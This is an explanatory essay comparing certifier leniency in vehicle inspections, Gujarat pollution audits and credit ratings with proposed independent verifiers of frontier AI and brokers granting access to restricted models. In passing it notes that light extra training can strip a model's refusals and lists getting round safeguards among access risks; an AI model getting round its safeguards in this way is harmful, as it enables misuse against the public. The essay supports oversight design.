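Bennett and colleagues used 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. They measured competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. After adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the year and the neighbourhood, they found that each extra station nearby was associated with a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. The average pass rate was 93%, so this amounts to slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would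 otherwise have failed. The first nearby rival seemed to have about three times the average effect. The effect was also positive when they measured competition over other distances or by driving time.

This effect is small compared with the fraud in older tests of tailpipe gases, where earlier researchers estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. However, many owners will drive more than 0.2 miles for a pass, so even a station with no rival within that distance has competitors. The study therefore does not show how strict a true monopoly would be.

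### Leniency or better service?

Stations with rivals might pass more cars because they repair them more carefully, which would be a benefit of competition. Bennett and colleagues used a quirk in the rules to distinguish this from cheating.

In these newer tests, the station reads the car's own computer, which records faults and turns on a warning light. A mechanic can erase the fault records without repairing anything, but this also resets several "readiness indicators", which show whether the computer has had time to check the car. They become ready again only after substantial driving. A car built between 1996 and 2000 may take the test with two indicators not ready, and a newer car with only one, so erasing the records is more likely to get an older car through.

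Bennett and colleagues estimate that the pass rate rose with competition only for older cars. If competition had led to better repairs, newer cars should have benefited too.

| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra station nearby (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All stations | +0.09 |
| Cars built 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars built 2001 or later | about 0 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 (not statistically significant) |
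| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |

The comparison between older and newer cars is good but imperfect evidence of cheating. Older cars fail more often, so competition can change more of their results, regardless of the rule on indicators. Comparing only cars built just before and just after the change would have reduced this problem.

The result for luxury cars fits the same explanation. Their owners were less likely to switch stations when others were nearby, so a station had less to gain by passing their cars.

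Bennett and colleagues also looked at 442 stations that test only their owners' vehicles, such as those of police departments and electricity companies. These stations do not compete for customers, and their pass rates fell by about 0.8 points for each additional station nearby. Competition cannot explain that fall, so these fleets probably differ from private cars in ways the adjustments did not capture, which makes them a weaker comparison group.

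New stations responded most strongly to competition. They could not offer introductory prices, and 40% of them stopped testing within a year. Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead the race to the bottom, but in their estimates new stations had higher pass rates than established ones only when there were at least five rivals nearby. With no rivals nearby, a new station's pass rate was almost a full point lower than an established station's.

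Higher pass rates near rivals suggest that stations cater to car owners, because owners' shopping around would not raise pass rates if every station were honest. An honest station that received unrepaired cars rejected elsewhere would test dirtier cars than average and should pass fewer of them. California's regulator drew a similar conclusion from its enforcement cases, in which some stations appeared to pass cars improperly to win customers' loyalty.

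The threat of punishment evidently did not stop the practice. New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of stations in 2010. Based on these audits and consumer complaints, the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, affecting fewer than 2% of stations.

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove cause and effect, because stations choose where to open. They estimate that competition within 0.2 miles accounted for at least 39,000 wrongful passes over the four years. They estimate that the extra pollution was equivalent to adding a million cars, but this assumes that the wrongly passed cars were among the dirtiest on the road.

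### Inspectors who may not do repairs

*Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022) found that Swedish vehicle inspection stations had higher pass rates where they faced more competition. Sweden ended its state monopoly in July 2010 and let private firms compete on price, but banned stations from repairing cars or selling parts. The Swedish result therefore can't be explained by a fixed price or a repair business, which might have caused the problem in New York. The study used 22.5 million tests from 2010 to 2015 and methods designed to allow for stations' choice of location.

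A ban on side business therefore does not remove the motive to be lenient, since the inspection fee is itself worth competing for. But competition also brought improvements. *Essays on competition and consumer choice* (Habte, 2018), another study of the Swedish market, found that competition led stations to open for longer, and that having stations closer to home was worth about 100 kronor (roughly $10) to the average car owner.

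### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Both inspection studies compare markets that differ in many ways. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed auditors' incentives in a randomised experiment.

A 1996 court ruling required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the factory and the state's pollution control board. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could lose it for filing a false report. An audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row.

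These safeguards achieved little. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid an average of only 24,000 (about $480) for an audit, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The board thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample contained 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, continued to hire their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

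- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

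Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the factories that still hired their own auditors. Auditors reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors did, so some clean factories were getting no credit for it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

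Under the new system, the share of false passes fell by 80%, to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at factories the researchers had assigned to it than at factories that had hired it. The drop was therefore not due to more honest firms joining the experiment. Some false reporting continued, with auditors placing 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' measurements.

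### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

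The board's penalties explain this pattern. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity less than 10% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution of up to one and a half times the limit, and more than 70% of the time when they found pollution above ten times the limit. Only the worst polluters therefore had much to fear from an accurate report. The size of the average reduction is also uncertain, because a few factories in the comparison group had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate roughly in half, to 0.11 standard deviations.

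### Which change made the difference?

Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each change contributed, because every factory in the treatment group got all of them. Testing each one separately would have required many more factories.

The changes also depend on each other. Even if a central fund paid every auditor the same fee, a reputation for leniency would still attract work if factories chose their auditors. Random assignment at the old price of 24,000 rupees would leave auditors too little money to take the samples. Without repeat readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the numbers, or accept a bribe from the factory. Adding up the separate effects of the four changes might therefore mislead, even if somebody could measure them.

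The reward for accuracy began a year later than the rest of the treatment, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution in the treatment group had been falling during the first year, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the reward started, with no similar jump in the comparison group. This suggests that the reward made auditors more accurate, although something else could have changed at the same time. The reward cannot account for the whole improvement, because auditors in the treatment group were already reporting more pollution than those in the comparison group in the first year.

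The experiment also did not vary the number of auditors. Dozens of audit firms operated in both years, yet reporting improved. The experiment is therefore evidence about who chooses, pays and checks the certifier. Having many certifiers may do little harm if they do not have to please the client to get work.

Gujarat's pollution board adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. India's national audit rules of August 2025 are less clear about how auditors are chosen. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* describes random selection, but Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies may also hire their own auditors and that the rules leave payment to later guidelines.

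### From measurements to expert judgement

Car owners and factories gain from a pass, while a false pass harms the people who breathe the air or use the water, who can rarely trace the harm to a particular test. As with appeals against credit ratings, clients contest only the errors that hurt them.

A decision about whether researchers may work with a dangerous technology has much the same structure but is harder to check. A college can repeat a pollution reading ten days later and compare the result with a legal limit. Judging whether a team is competent and its project is worth the risk is partly forecasting, so a second reviewer might disagree with the first without showing who was too lenient. Gujarat paid auditors to match the colleges' readings, but paying reviewers to agree with a second reviewer might just reward conventional opinions.

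Leniency is also harder to detect when a certifier handles few cases. Suppose an inspector passes 95% of cars when an honest one would pass 93%. That gap exceeds two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, after about 650 tests. The average New York station carried out about 610 tests a year, so a regulator could notice the gap in little more than a year. For a panel that judged 50 research proposals a year, collecting the same evidence would take 13 years.

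Some checks on researchers resemble an emissions test because a second person can repeat them. That person can confirm an applicant's identity and employer, or inspect whether a laboratory has installed the security controls it promised. Unannounced repeat checks could expose leniency in these areas, but they would reveal much less about the quality of a reviewer's scientific judgement.

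## AI developers choosing their own verifiers

Under most plans for independent verification organizations (IVOs), the government would license or designate several of these private bodies, which would compete for AI developers' business. They are the closest current parallel to competing access brokers, although they would assess developers rather than researchers.

### From regulatory markets to IVOs

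The idea of letting AI developers choose their own verifiers goes back to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. *Regulatory Markets*, which she wrote with a co-author at Anthropic, proposes that governments license private regulators and hold them to account for safety. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version. Developers could seek certification from a private body that the government authorises and oversees, and in return they would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

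Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that turned the proposal into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the resulting model, in which the government sets safety outcomes, competing IVOs test whether AI systems meet them, and companies take part to earn public trust and legal clarity.

Supporters expect competition to improve the tests. Suppose the government requires that a model not give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. One IVO asks the model a fixed list of questions. Another discovers that a little extra training removes the model's refusals, and tests for that too. The second IVO can adopt the better method at once, whereas a government agency might need a year to rewrite a rule. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, opposes the IVO approach but accepts that legislators understand AI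 systems less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules soon go out of date.

However, competition rewards quicker or cheaper tests more reliably than tests that find more faults. A developer has reason to pay for finding more faults only if it wants to know about them, or if customers care which IVO approved the system.

### The law in December 2026

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 and takes effect in January. Weil's essay of 29 July says the bill had failed, but it passed afterwards. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating IVOs, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). IVOs must be independent of the companies they assess, but the scheme is voluntary, as Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*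 explains.

Under an early version of SB 813, if someone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. The digest of the final law mentions no such presumption.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The paper's summary of the law lists no rule on who chooses or pays the auditors, and no benefit from a favourable finding.

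Connecticut passed a law in May that sets up a pilot in which its Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs and companies may volunteer for verification. Illinois went further in July with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. Auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies. It is unclear how strictly regulators will read that phrase if the developer pays the auditor's fee.

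The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that has not become law, would require the largest developers to hire IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. The version introduced in July calls for an assessment every six months. A revised version would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

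Weil notes that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers under the California, Connecticut and federal plans.

| Measure | Must developers take part? | Who picks the verifier | Who pays | What a favourable finding is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The developer, among designated IVOs | Typically the developer | Reputation |
| Connecticut pilot | No | The company, among up to five approved IVOs | Typically the company | Reputation, and supporting evidence in civil lawsuits |
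| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Apparently the developer, as no public body designates auditors | Apparently the developer | A clean result in an audit the law requires |
| FRONTIER Act (July version, not law) | Yes, every six months | The developer, among licensed IVOs | The developer | No adverse report to federal officials |

The less the value of a favourable finding depends on who issued it, the more a developer gains from a lenient verifier. Under California's final law, approval from an IVO that nobody respects would be worth little. But if a law requires an audit and treats all qualified auditors alike, the developer has less reason to hire a strict one. Credit ratings had the same problem when financial rules gave an A from any recognised agency the same effect. Fathom wants verification to be mandatory for catastrophic risks, but concedes that a competitive marketplace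 suits voluntary schemes better than mandatory ones.

### The objection from credit ratings

Weil argues that this arrangement repeats the mistake of the issuer-pays model. An IVO that needs repeat business has reason to grade leniently, and a developer that shops around will find a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues, two of whom work at the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, make the same comparison with the agencies that rated mortgage securities before 2008. Those two know the market well but have a stake in its rules.

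IVOs could face more pressure from each client than credit rating agencies did, because there are even fewer frontier AI developers than the dozen arrangers that dominated the business in subprime securities. A verifier with four equally large clients would lose a quarter of its income if one left.

Evaluators may also be lenient for reasons other than money. Kalkar and colleagues cite research from the Center for Democracy & Technology, which found that many evaluators share social circles and views about AI risk with developers' employees. A developer can also influence even a strict verifier by limiting what it sees. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore let verifiers report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding information.

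Defenders of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American product tester that consumers trust even though manufacturers pay it. Weil replies that UL earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers, who lost money when a faulty product burned down a building. Today the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they want strict testing. But much of the harm from a frontier model could fall on people who never bought or used it. Like people who breathe the exhaust of a wrongly approved car, they have no influence over which verifier the developer hires. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at risk would do the checking.

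An opinion article in Fortune (2026) defends IVOs by pointing out that drug companies do not have the final say on their own trials, and public companies do not decide whether their accounts pass an audit. But public companies do hire and pay their auditors, and after the Enron scandal Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to oversee those auditors. The comparison therefore supports private verifiers only if someone inspects them too.

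*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which supports private auditing, proposes standard terms of engagement to keep companies from shopping for favourable auditors. It also calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties and for people to wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. Ball and Weil contributed to the paper, though contributors did not have to endorse all of it. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, heads the institute AVERI, whose funders include Fathom and an AI insurance company (Fortune, 2026).

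Standard terms that required every auditor to examine the same systems with the same access would stop developers from shopping for the narrowest review. Developers could still choose the auditor most likely to judge the evidence leniently.

### Would licensing keep verifiers strict?

Fathom's answer is to separate the company that builds a system from the independent verification organization (IVO) that tests it and the government that sets the standard. The government also licenses IVOs and can revoke their licences. An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025, for instance, would allow revocation if an IVO lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete.

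Licensing alone has not reliably kept certifiers strict. The SEC had officially recognised the agencies that gave AAA ratings to bad mortgage securities. New York licensed its vehicle inspection stations, and auditors in Gujarat could lose their certification for a false report, but leniency continued in both places. A licence shows that a certifier was qualified when it applied, but it is a poor guide to how the certifier will treat an important client later.

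The threat of revocation works only if the regulator can detect leniency, and frontier developers will provide few cases to learn from. Suppose an honest verifier would approve 80% of the systems it assesses, and a lenient one 95%. Under the two-standard-error test applied earlier to vehicle inspectors, a regulator would need 29 assessments to detect the difference. A verifier that assessed two developers twice a year each would take more than seven years to reach 29. Accidents would not reveal much either, because a catastrophe is unlikely in any one year even if a verifier approves a dangerous model. A lenient verifier could therefore operate for a long time before a model it approved caused one.

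A regulator may also hesitate to remove a verifier that developers need. If Connecticut approved five IVOs, expelling one would remove a fifth of them. In a state that requires annual audits, expelling an auditor might leave some developers unable to comply.

Weil also objects that a regulator needs technical expertise to tell whether a verifier is too lenient, which supporters of IVOs say governments lack. This is a serious objection, though Weil may overstate it. Checking a sample of someone else's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it, and in Gujarat, engineering colleges repeated only a fifth of the auditors' readings. But repeat checks work less well for expert judgement, which makes up much of an AI evaluation, than for physical measurements.

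A better defence is for the government to set its own safety standard for AI. It could then object even to an IVO that was openly lenient, which is a power the SEC never had over ratings.

This only works if the standard is specific enough to show when an IVO has departed from it. At present, evaluators often work out the criteria with the client. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, said she helps clients define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time". Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, said no hard standards yet define what counts as sufficient testing. Without such standards, the company under evaluation helps set the standard its evaluator applies. The revised FRONTIER Act would not solve this at the federal level because it sets no binding safety standards.

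Legal immunity could weaken verifiers' incentive to be careful. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This might encourage new evaluators to enter the field, because many fear open-ended liability, but it would also shield them from lawsuits over careless approvals. By contrast, Congress made it easier for investors to sue rating agencies after the financial crisis.

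Defenders have a better argument in the history of insurance ratings. S&P won business from strong insurers by being stricter than A.M. Best, because its grade set them apart from weaker ones. A developer with good safeguards might likewise hire a strict verifier to impress customers. Brundage told Fortune that large businesses buying AI models may start to demand audits. They would have good reason to care whether a model is reliable and keeps their data secure, but less reason to pay extra for a strict judgement on risks that fall mainly on other people.

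### Embedded evaluators in autumn 2026

Developers have begun choosing outside evaluators before any licensing scheme is in operation. On 18 September Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company, test its newest models and check its safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic is paying for the work itself, although it said in the announcement that money from a common fund or the government would be better, but that neither source exists yet.

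Accenture is also the largest business user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The fees Anthropic pays may be a small part of Accenture's revenue, but they could matter a lot to its new evaluation business. Managers at Accenture who fear losing the contract or damaging a valuable partnership have reason to avoid harsh conclusions.

In October Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR will publish its results, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. The article also reports that the team's six members have company equipment and office space.

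Evaluators' right to publish had already caused a dispute. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised editorial independence days later. But *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports, citing two people, that both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival.

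*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict control on 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. Newer evaluators must let Anthropic review and approve what they write until they are familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It normally cuts confidential details, and evaluators may disclose when the cuts are large.

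Companies have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets and withhold some details that could help attackers. But the evidence needed to judge a model's risk is often commercially sensitive too, so a company could remove damaging evidence for an apparently good reason. Anthropic's right of approval also applies to the evaluators who have worked with the company least, and they may be especially anxious to be hired again.

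The two sides also discussed barring evaluators who work inside one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but it could make an evaluator more dependent on a single client. It would also make it harder for evaluators to compare companies and notice if one had unusually weak safeguards.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce followed in November. Apollo described its terms in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently.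 If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined.

These terms partly protect readers from selective publication. If an evaluator reports that the developer withheld its confirmation, readers can become more sceptical, as investors can when they know an issuer has hidden a rating. But readers still cannot tell how serious the missing evidence was.

Developers had some control before these agreements. The companies that participated in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

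### Has any developer shopped for a lenient verifier?

As of December 2026, no public report appears to show a developer dropping a verifier because of an unfavourable finding, or a verifier softening its judgement to keep a client. Shopping and catering among AI verifiers are still predictions. Leniency is more likely because developers choose their evaluators, at least one pays an evaluator directly, and two have sought control over publication. The licensed market is too new to test these predictions, since Illinois does not require audits until 2028 and California has until then to set up its system.

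OpenAI's choice of evaluators is some evidence against rating shopping so far. Mowshowitz criticises the limits on their access but thinks all four are good choices. Goodfire is a less clear case, because it will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down.

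Developers currently undergo evaluation voluntarily and want to reassure the public, so they have a good reason to hire respected evaluators instead of ones known to be lenient. This reason will weaken if a law accepts a report from any qualified verifier. Good behaviour under voluntary arrangements is therefore limited evidence of how developers will behave once audits are compulsory.

Shopping could also occur without outsiders noticing. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually give evaluators access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A developer could consult three evaluators and hire the one that proposed the easiest tests, and its published report would look the same as if it had consulted only one.

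## Would competing access brokers lower their standards?

The argument that competing access brokers would lower their standards rests on five premises:

1. Clients can choose which broker handles an application.
2. A broker's income or standing depends on the clients who choose it.
3. Those clients prefer laxer terms.
4. The people whom laxity harms cannot see it or cannot punish it.
5. Concern for its reputation is too weak to keep a broker strict.

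If all five conditions hold, a broker that relaxes its terms wins clients and loses little, so catering is profitable. Shopping requires only that applicants can try several brokers and that honest brokers sometimes make mistakes.

Researcher vetting and security requirements need separate tests because researchers want quick approval, while developers want to keep their models' weights secret and may not mind if researchers have to wait. Full access brokers do not exist yet, so the closest evidence comes from the programmes through which developers, universities and public bodies already grant access.

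### Would brokers vet researchers less carefully?

Researchers already have some choice of gatekeeper. A security specialist whom Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI, though for a different model. Some intermediaries also exist. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten programmes that offer academics advanced AI models or the computing power to run them. Developers ran six, a public agency ran one, and universities or a consortium ran three. The University of Toronto's Data Sciences Institute, for instance, awards credits for Claude's API. It also chooses among applicants, though its decisions are much less sensitive than deciding who may use a model without safeguards.

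How a broker earns its money determines whether it depends on the researchers it approves. Lavinda found that programmes usually count what they award, such as seats or credits, and that seven of the ten reported no measure of how recipients used their access or what resulted. Suppose a foundation judges a broker in the same way and pays it $5,000 for each researcher it places. The broker has 400 applicants. If it checks each one thoroughly for $1,500, it approves 300 and has $900,000 left after paying for the checks. If it checks each one quickly for $300, it approves 360 and has $1.68 million left.

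The broker in this example gains from lax checks even without a rival, so the method of payment is itself a problem. Competition makes it worse, because an applicant who dislikes thorough checks can go to another broker, which then collects the $5,000. The study doesn't show that counting awards has led any programme to approve unfit applicants. It covers only a few programmes, mostly American, and they may measure more than they publish.

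Most researchers probably want a quick answer rather than lax vetting, but a broker can answer sooner if it checks less. Delays can be serious. One university in Lavinda's study required a review even of free AI tools. When a researcher there asked to use a 25-seat workspace that a developer had already awarded, the university sent only an automated receipt for at least 18 days. Demand for restricted models is also strong. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws.

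A researcher with a good record might prefer a strict broker if its approval led to deeper access. Strong insurers hired S&P for a similar reason. But this works only if developers give more weight to a strict broker's approval.

The premise about invisible harm is only partly true of vetting. The victim of a cyberattack will rarely learn which model the attacker used, let alone which broker approved the attacker. But the developer runs the model and can often see what approved researchers do with it, which gives it a much better view than an investor has of a rated company. OpenAI says in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it may restrict its more permissive models when customers reach them through other companies' platforms, because it may know less about who is using the model and why. A broker that gave researchers access through its own platform could limit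 the developer's view in the same way.

Reputation should also restrain brokers more than it restrained rating agencies. There are only a few frontier developers, and if one caught a broker approving dangerous applicants, the broker could lose the others too. But misuse is rare, so developers would struggle to tell a lax broker from a careful one. Suppose one in 1,000 of a careful broker's researchers misuses a model each year, compared with one in 200 of a lax broker's. If each broker has 200 researchers, the lax one has a 37% chance of getting through a year without an incident, and the careful one 82%. Over three years, the chances fall to 5% and 55%. Developers would therefore need years of records to distinguish the two, and the lax broker could keep approving dangerous applicants in the meantime.

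Brokers are therefore most likely to cater to the researchers they vet when their funding depends on how many people they place and developers treat all brokers' approvals alike. Neither condition is inevitable, but shopping could be a problem even without them.

### Applying until somebody says yes

Suppose each of five brokers wrongly approves an unfit applicant 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An unfit applicant who is willing to try all five therefore has a 41% chance of getting in, even though no broker has relaxed its standard. To bring that chance back to 10%, each broker would have to cut its error rate to about 2%.

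If the brokers also cater to applicants, the two effects combine. The last column of the table shows a case in which catering doubles each broker's error rate.

| Brokers the applicant can try | Chance of getting in if each errs 10% of the time | Chance if each errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 19% | 36% |
| 3 | 27% | 49% |
| 5 | 41% | 67% |

The real figures would probably be lower, because brokers, like rating agencies, would often make the same mistakes as each other. A good forgery, for example, might fool all of them. They are more likely to disagree about whether a team is skilled enough or whether a project is worth its risks, so shopping would help applicants most where vetting relies on judgement.

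Reapplying also helps fit applicants who were wrongly refused. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are unfit, and each broker also wrongly refuses 10% of the fit ones. A single broker would approve 855 fit applicants and 5 unfit ones. If everyone it refused tried the other four, almost all 950 fit applicants would get in, along with about 20 unfit ones. The extra brokers would therefore admit about 95 more fit applicants and 15 more unfit ones. That is probably worthwhile for access to a model's public version, but with a version without safeguards, a single malicious user might do enough harm to outweigh the good done by the 95 additional fit applicants.

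### The developer's veto

If a developer can refuse a broker's choice, an unfit applicant has to pass a second check. If the developer checks each approved applicant independently and also errs 10% of the time, the applicant's chance of getting in after five tries falls from 41% to about 4%. Hurel and colleagues likewise treat vetting outside evaluators as a responsibility shared by the developer and the evaluator.

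However, one purpose of a broker is to spare the developer this work. If the developer only glances at the file and refuses one in ten of the unfit people who reach it, an unfit applicant's chance of getting in is still 37%. The developer also sees only the approval, so unless somebody tells it that four brokers have already refused an applicant, it will give the fifth broker's approval too much weight.

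A developer has the most reason to use its veto carefully when an applicant might steal its secrets, and less when the likely victims are other people. It may also be tempted to refuse an honest researcher whose findings could embarrass it. The veto is therefore a useful second check on competence and identity, but it can't replace careful vetting by the broker.

### Rival gatekeepers in 2026

Developers' trusted-access programmes, which let vetted users work with fewer safeguards, offer some evidence of how gatekeepers behave when they have rivals. In April 2026 the two leading cybersecurity programmes set very different limits. Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI said it was not practical or appropriate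 to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective checks, such as proof of identity, which it wanted to automate over time.

If the rivals had been in a race to the bottom, Anthropic would have loosened its terms and OpenAI would have had no reason to tighten its own. Anthropic did widen access. Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that by June the company was expanding the Mythos programme from about 50 organisations to about 200, though each had to meet its security criteria. But OpenAI tightened access on 30 April by restricting its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). This may have been a small change, since OpenAI had already said it would start with vetted users.

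Both companies continued to vary access with the power of the model. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers in its Cyber Verification Program, so that security teams could apply for the level that suited their work (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). In November OpenAI first offered its newer GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, 2026). OpenAI's cybersecurity plan calls for stronger vetting for more powerful or permissive models. Similarly, in biology, the company offers a specialised model to vetted developers and US government partners (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

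This looks more like caution about new models than a race to the bottom. But the number of users a company admits is weak evidence of how carefully it checked them, and a few months is a short time to judge by. A developer that approves the wrong person also puts its own model at risk, while a broker would be risking somebody else's. Still, a developer can earn money from the users it approves. Anthropic's programme, for example, is open only to paying customers.

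Government pressure may explain some of the caution. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the US Commerce Department effectively banned Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model in June. Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with an order against their use by foreign nationals. Two weeks later the government let it offer one of them to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, and said this should not become the long-term default. Developers had good reason to be strict when the government could take a product off the market, and brokers might be less strict if nobody had that power over them.

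### Who wants strict security?

A developer could lose its most valuable property through a broker's weak security, whereas an issuer loses nothing when an agency overrates its bond. It is therefore doubtful that clients would prefer laxer security terms, at least when the client is a developer, though how doubtful depends on who would suffer from a breach.

The framework by Hurel and colleagues helps to separate these cases. They developed it at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, through a taskforce that drew on 39 experts, including people from frontier AI companies. They describe seven kinds of security risk, with harmful use of the model as a possible result, and rate how much each kind of access contributes to these risks. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access.

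The table gives some of these ratings. The last column is an inference about who would bear most of the loss and is not part of the framework.

| Risk | Sending queries | Reading the model's internals | Altering the model | Main loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium | Developer |
| Copying the developer's methods | Low | Medium | Not rated | Developer |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High | Developer and its users |
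| Getting round safeguards | High | Medium | High | Mostly the public |
| Using the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High | Mostly the public |

Google develops frontier models and supported the project, so the framework may give too much weight to developers' property. However, it also covers harm to the public, and Hurel and colleagues argue for meaningful outside access. They call the framework's ratings, which are expert judgements, indicative, and some of the threats are still hypothetical. The ratings can help a broker decide which controls to apply, but they do not measure how often breaches happen.

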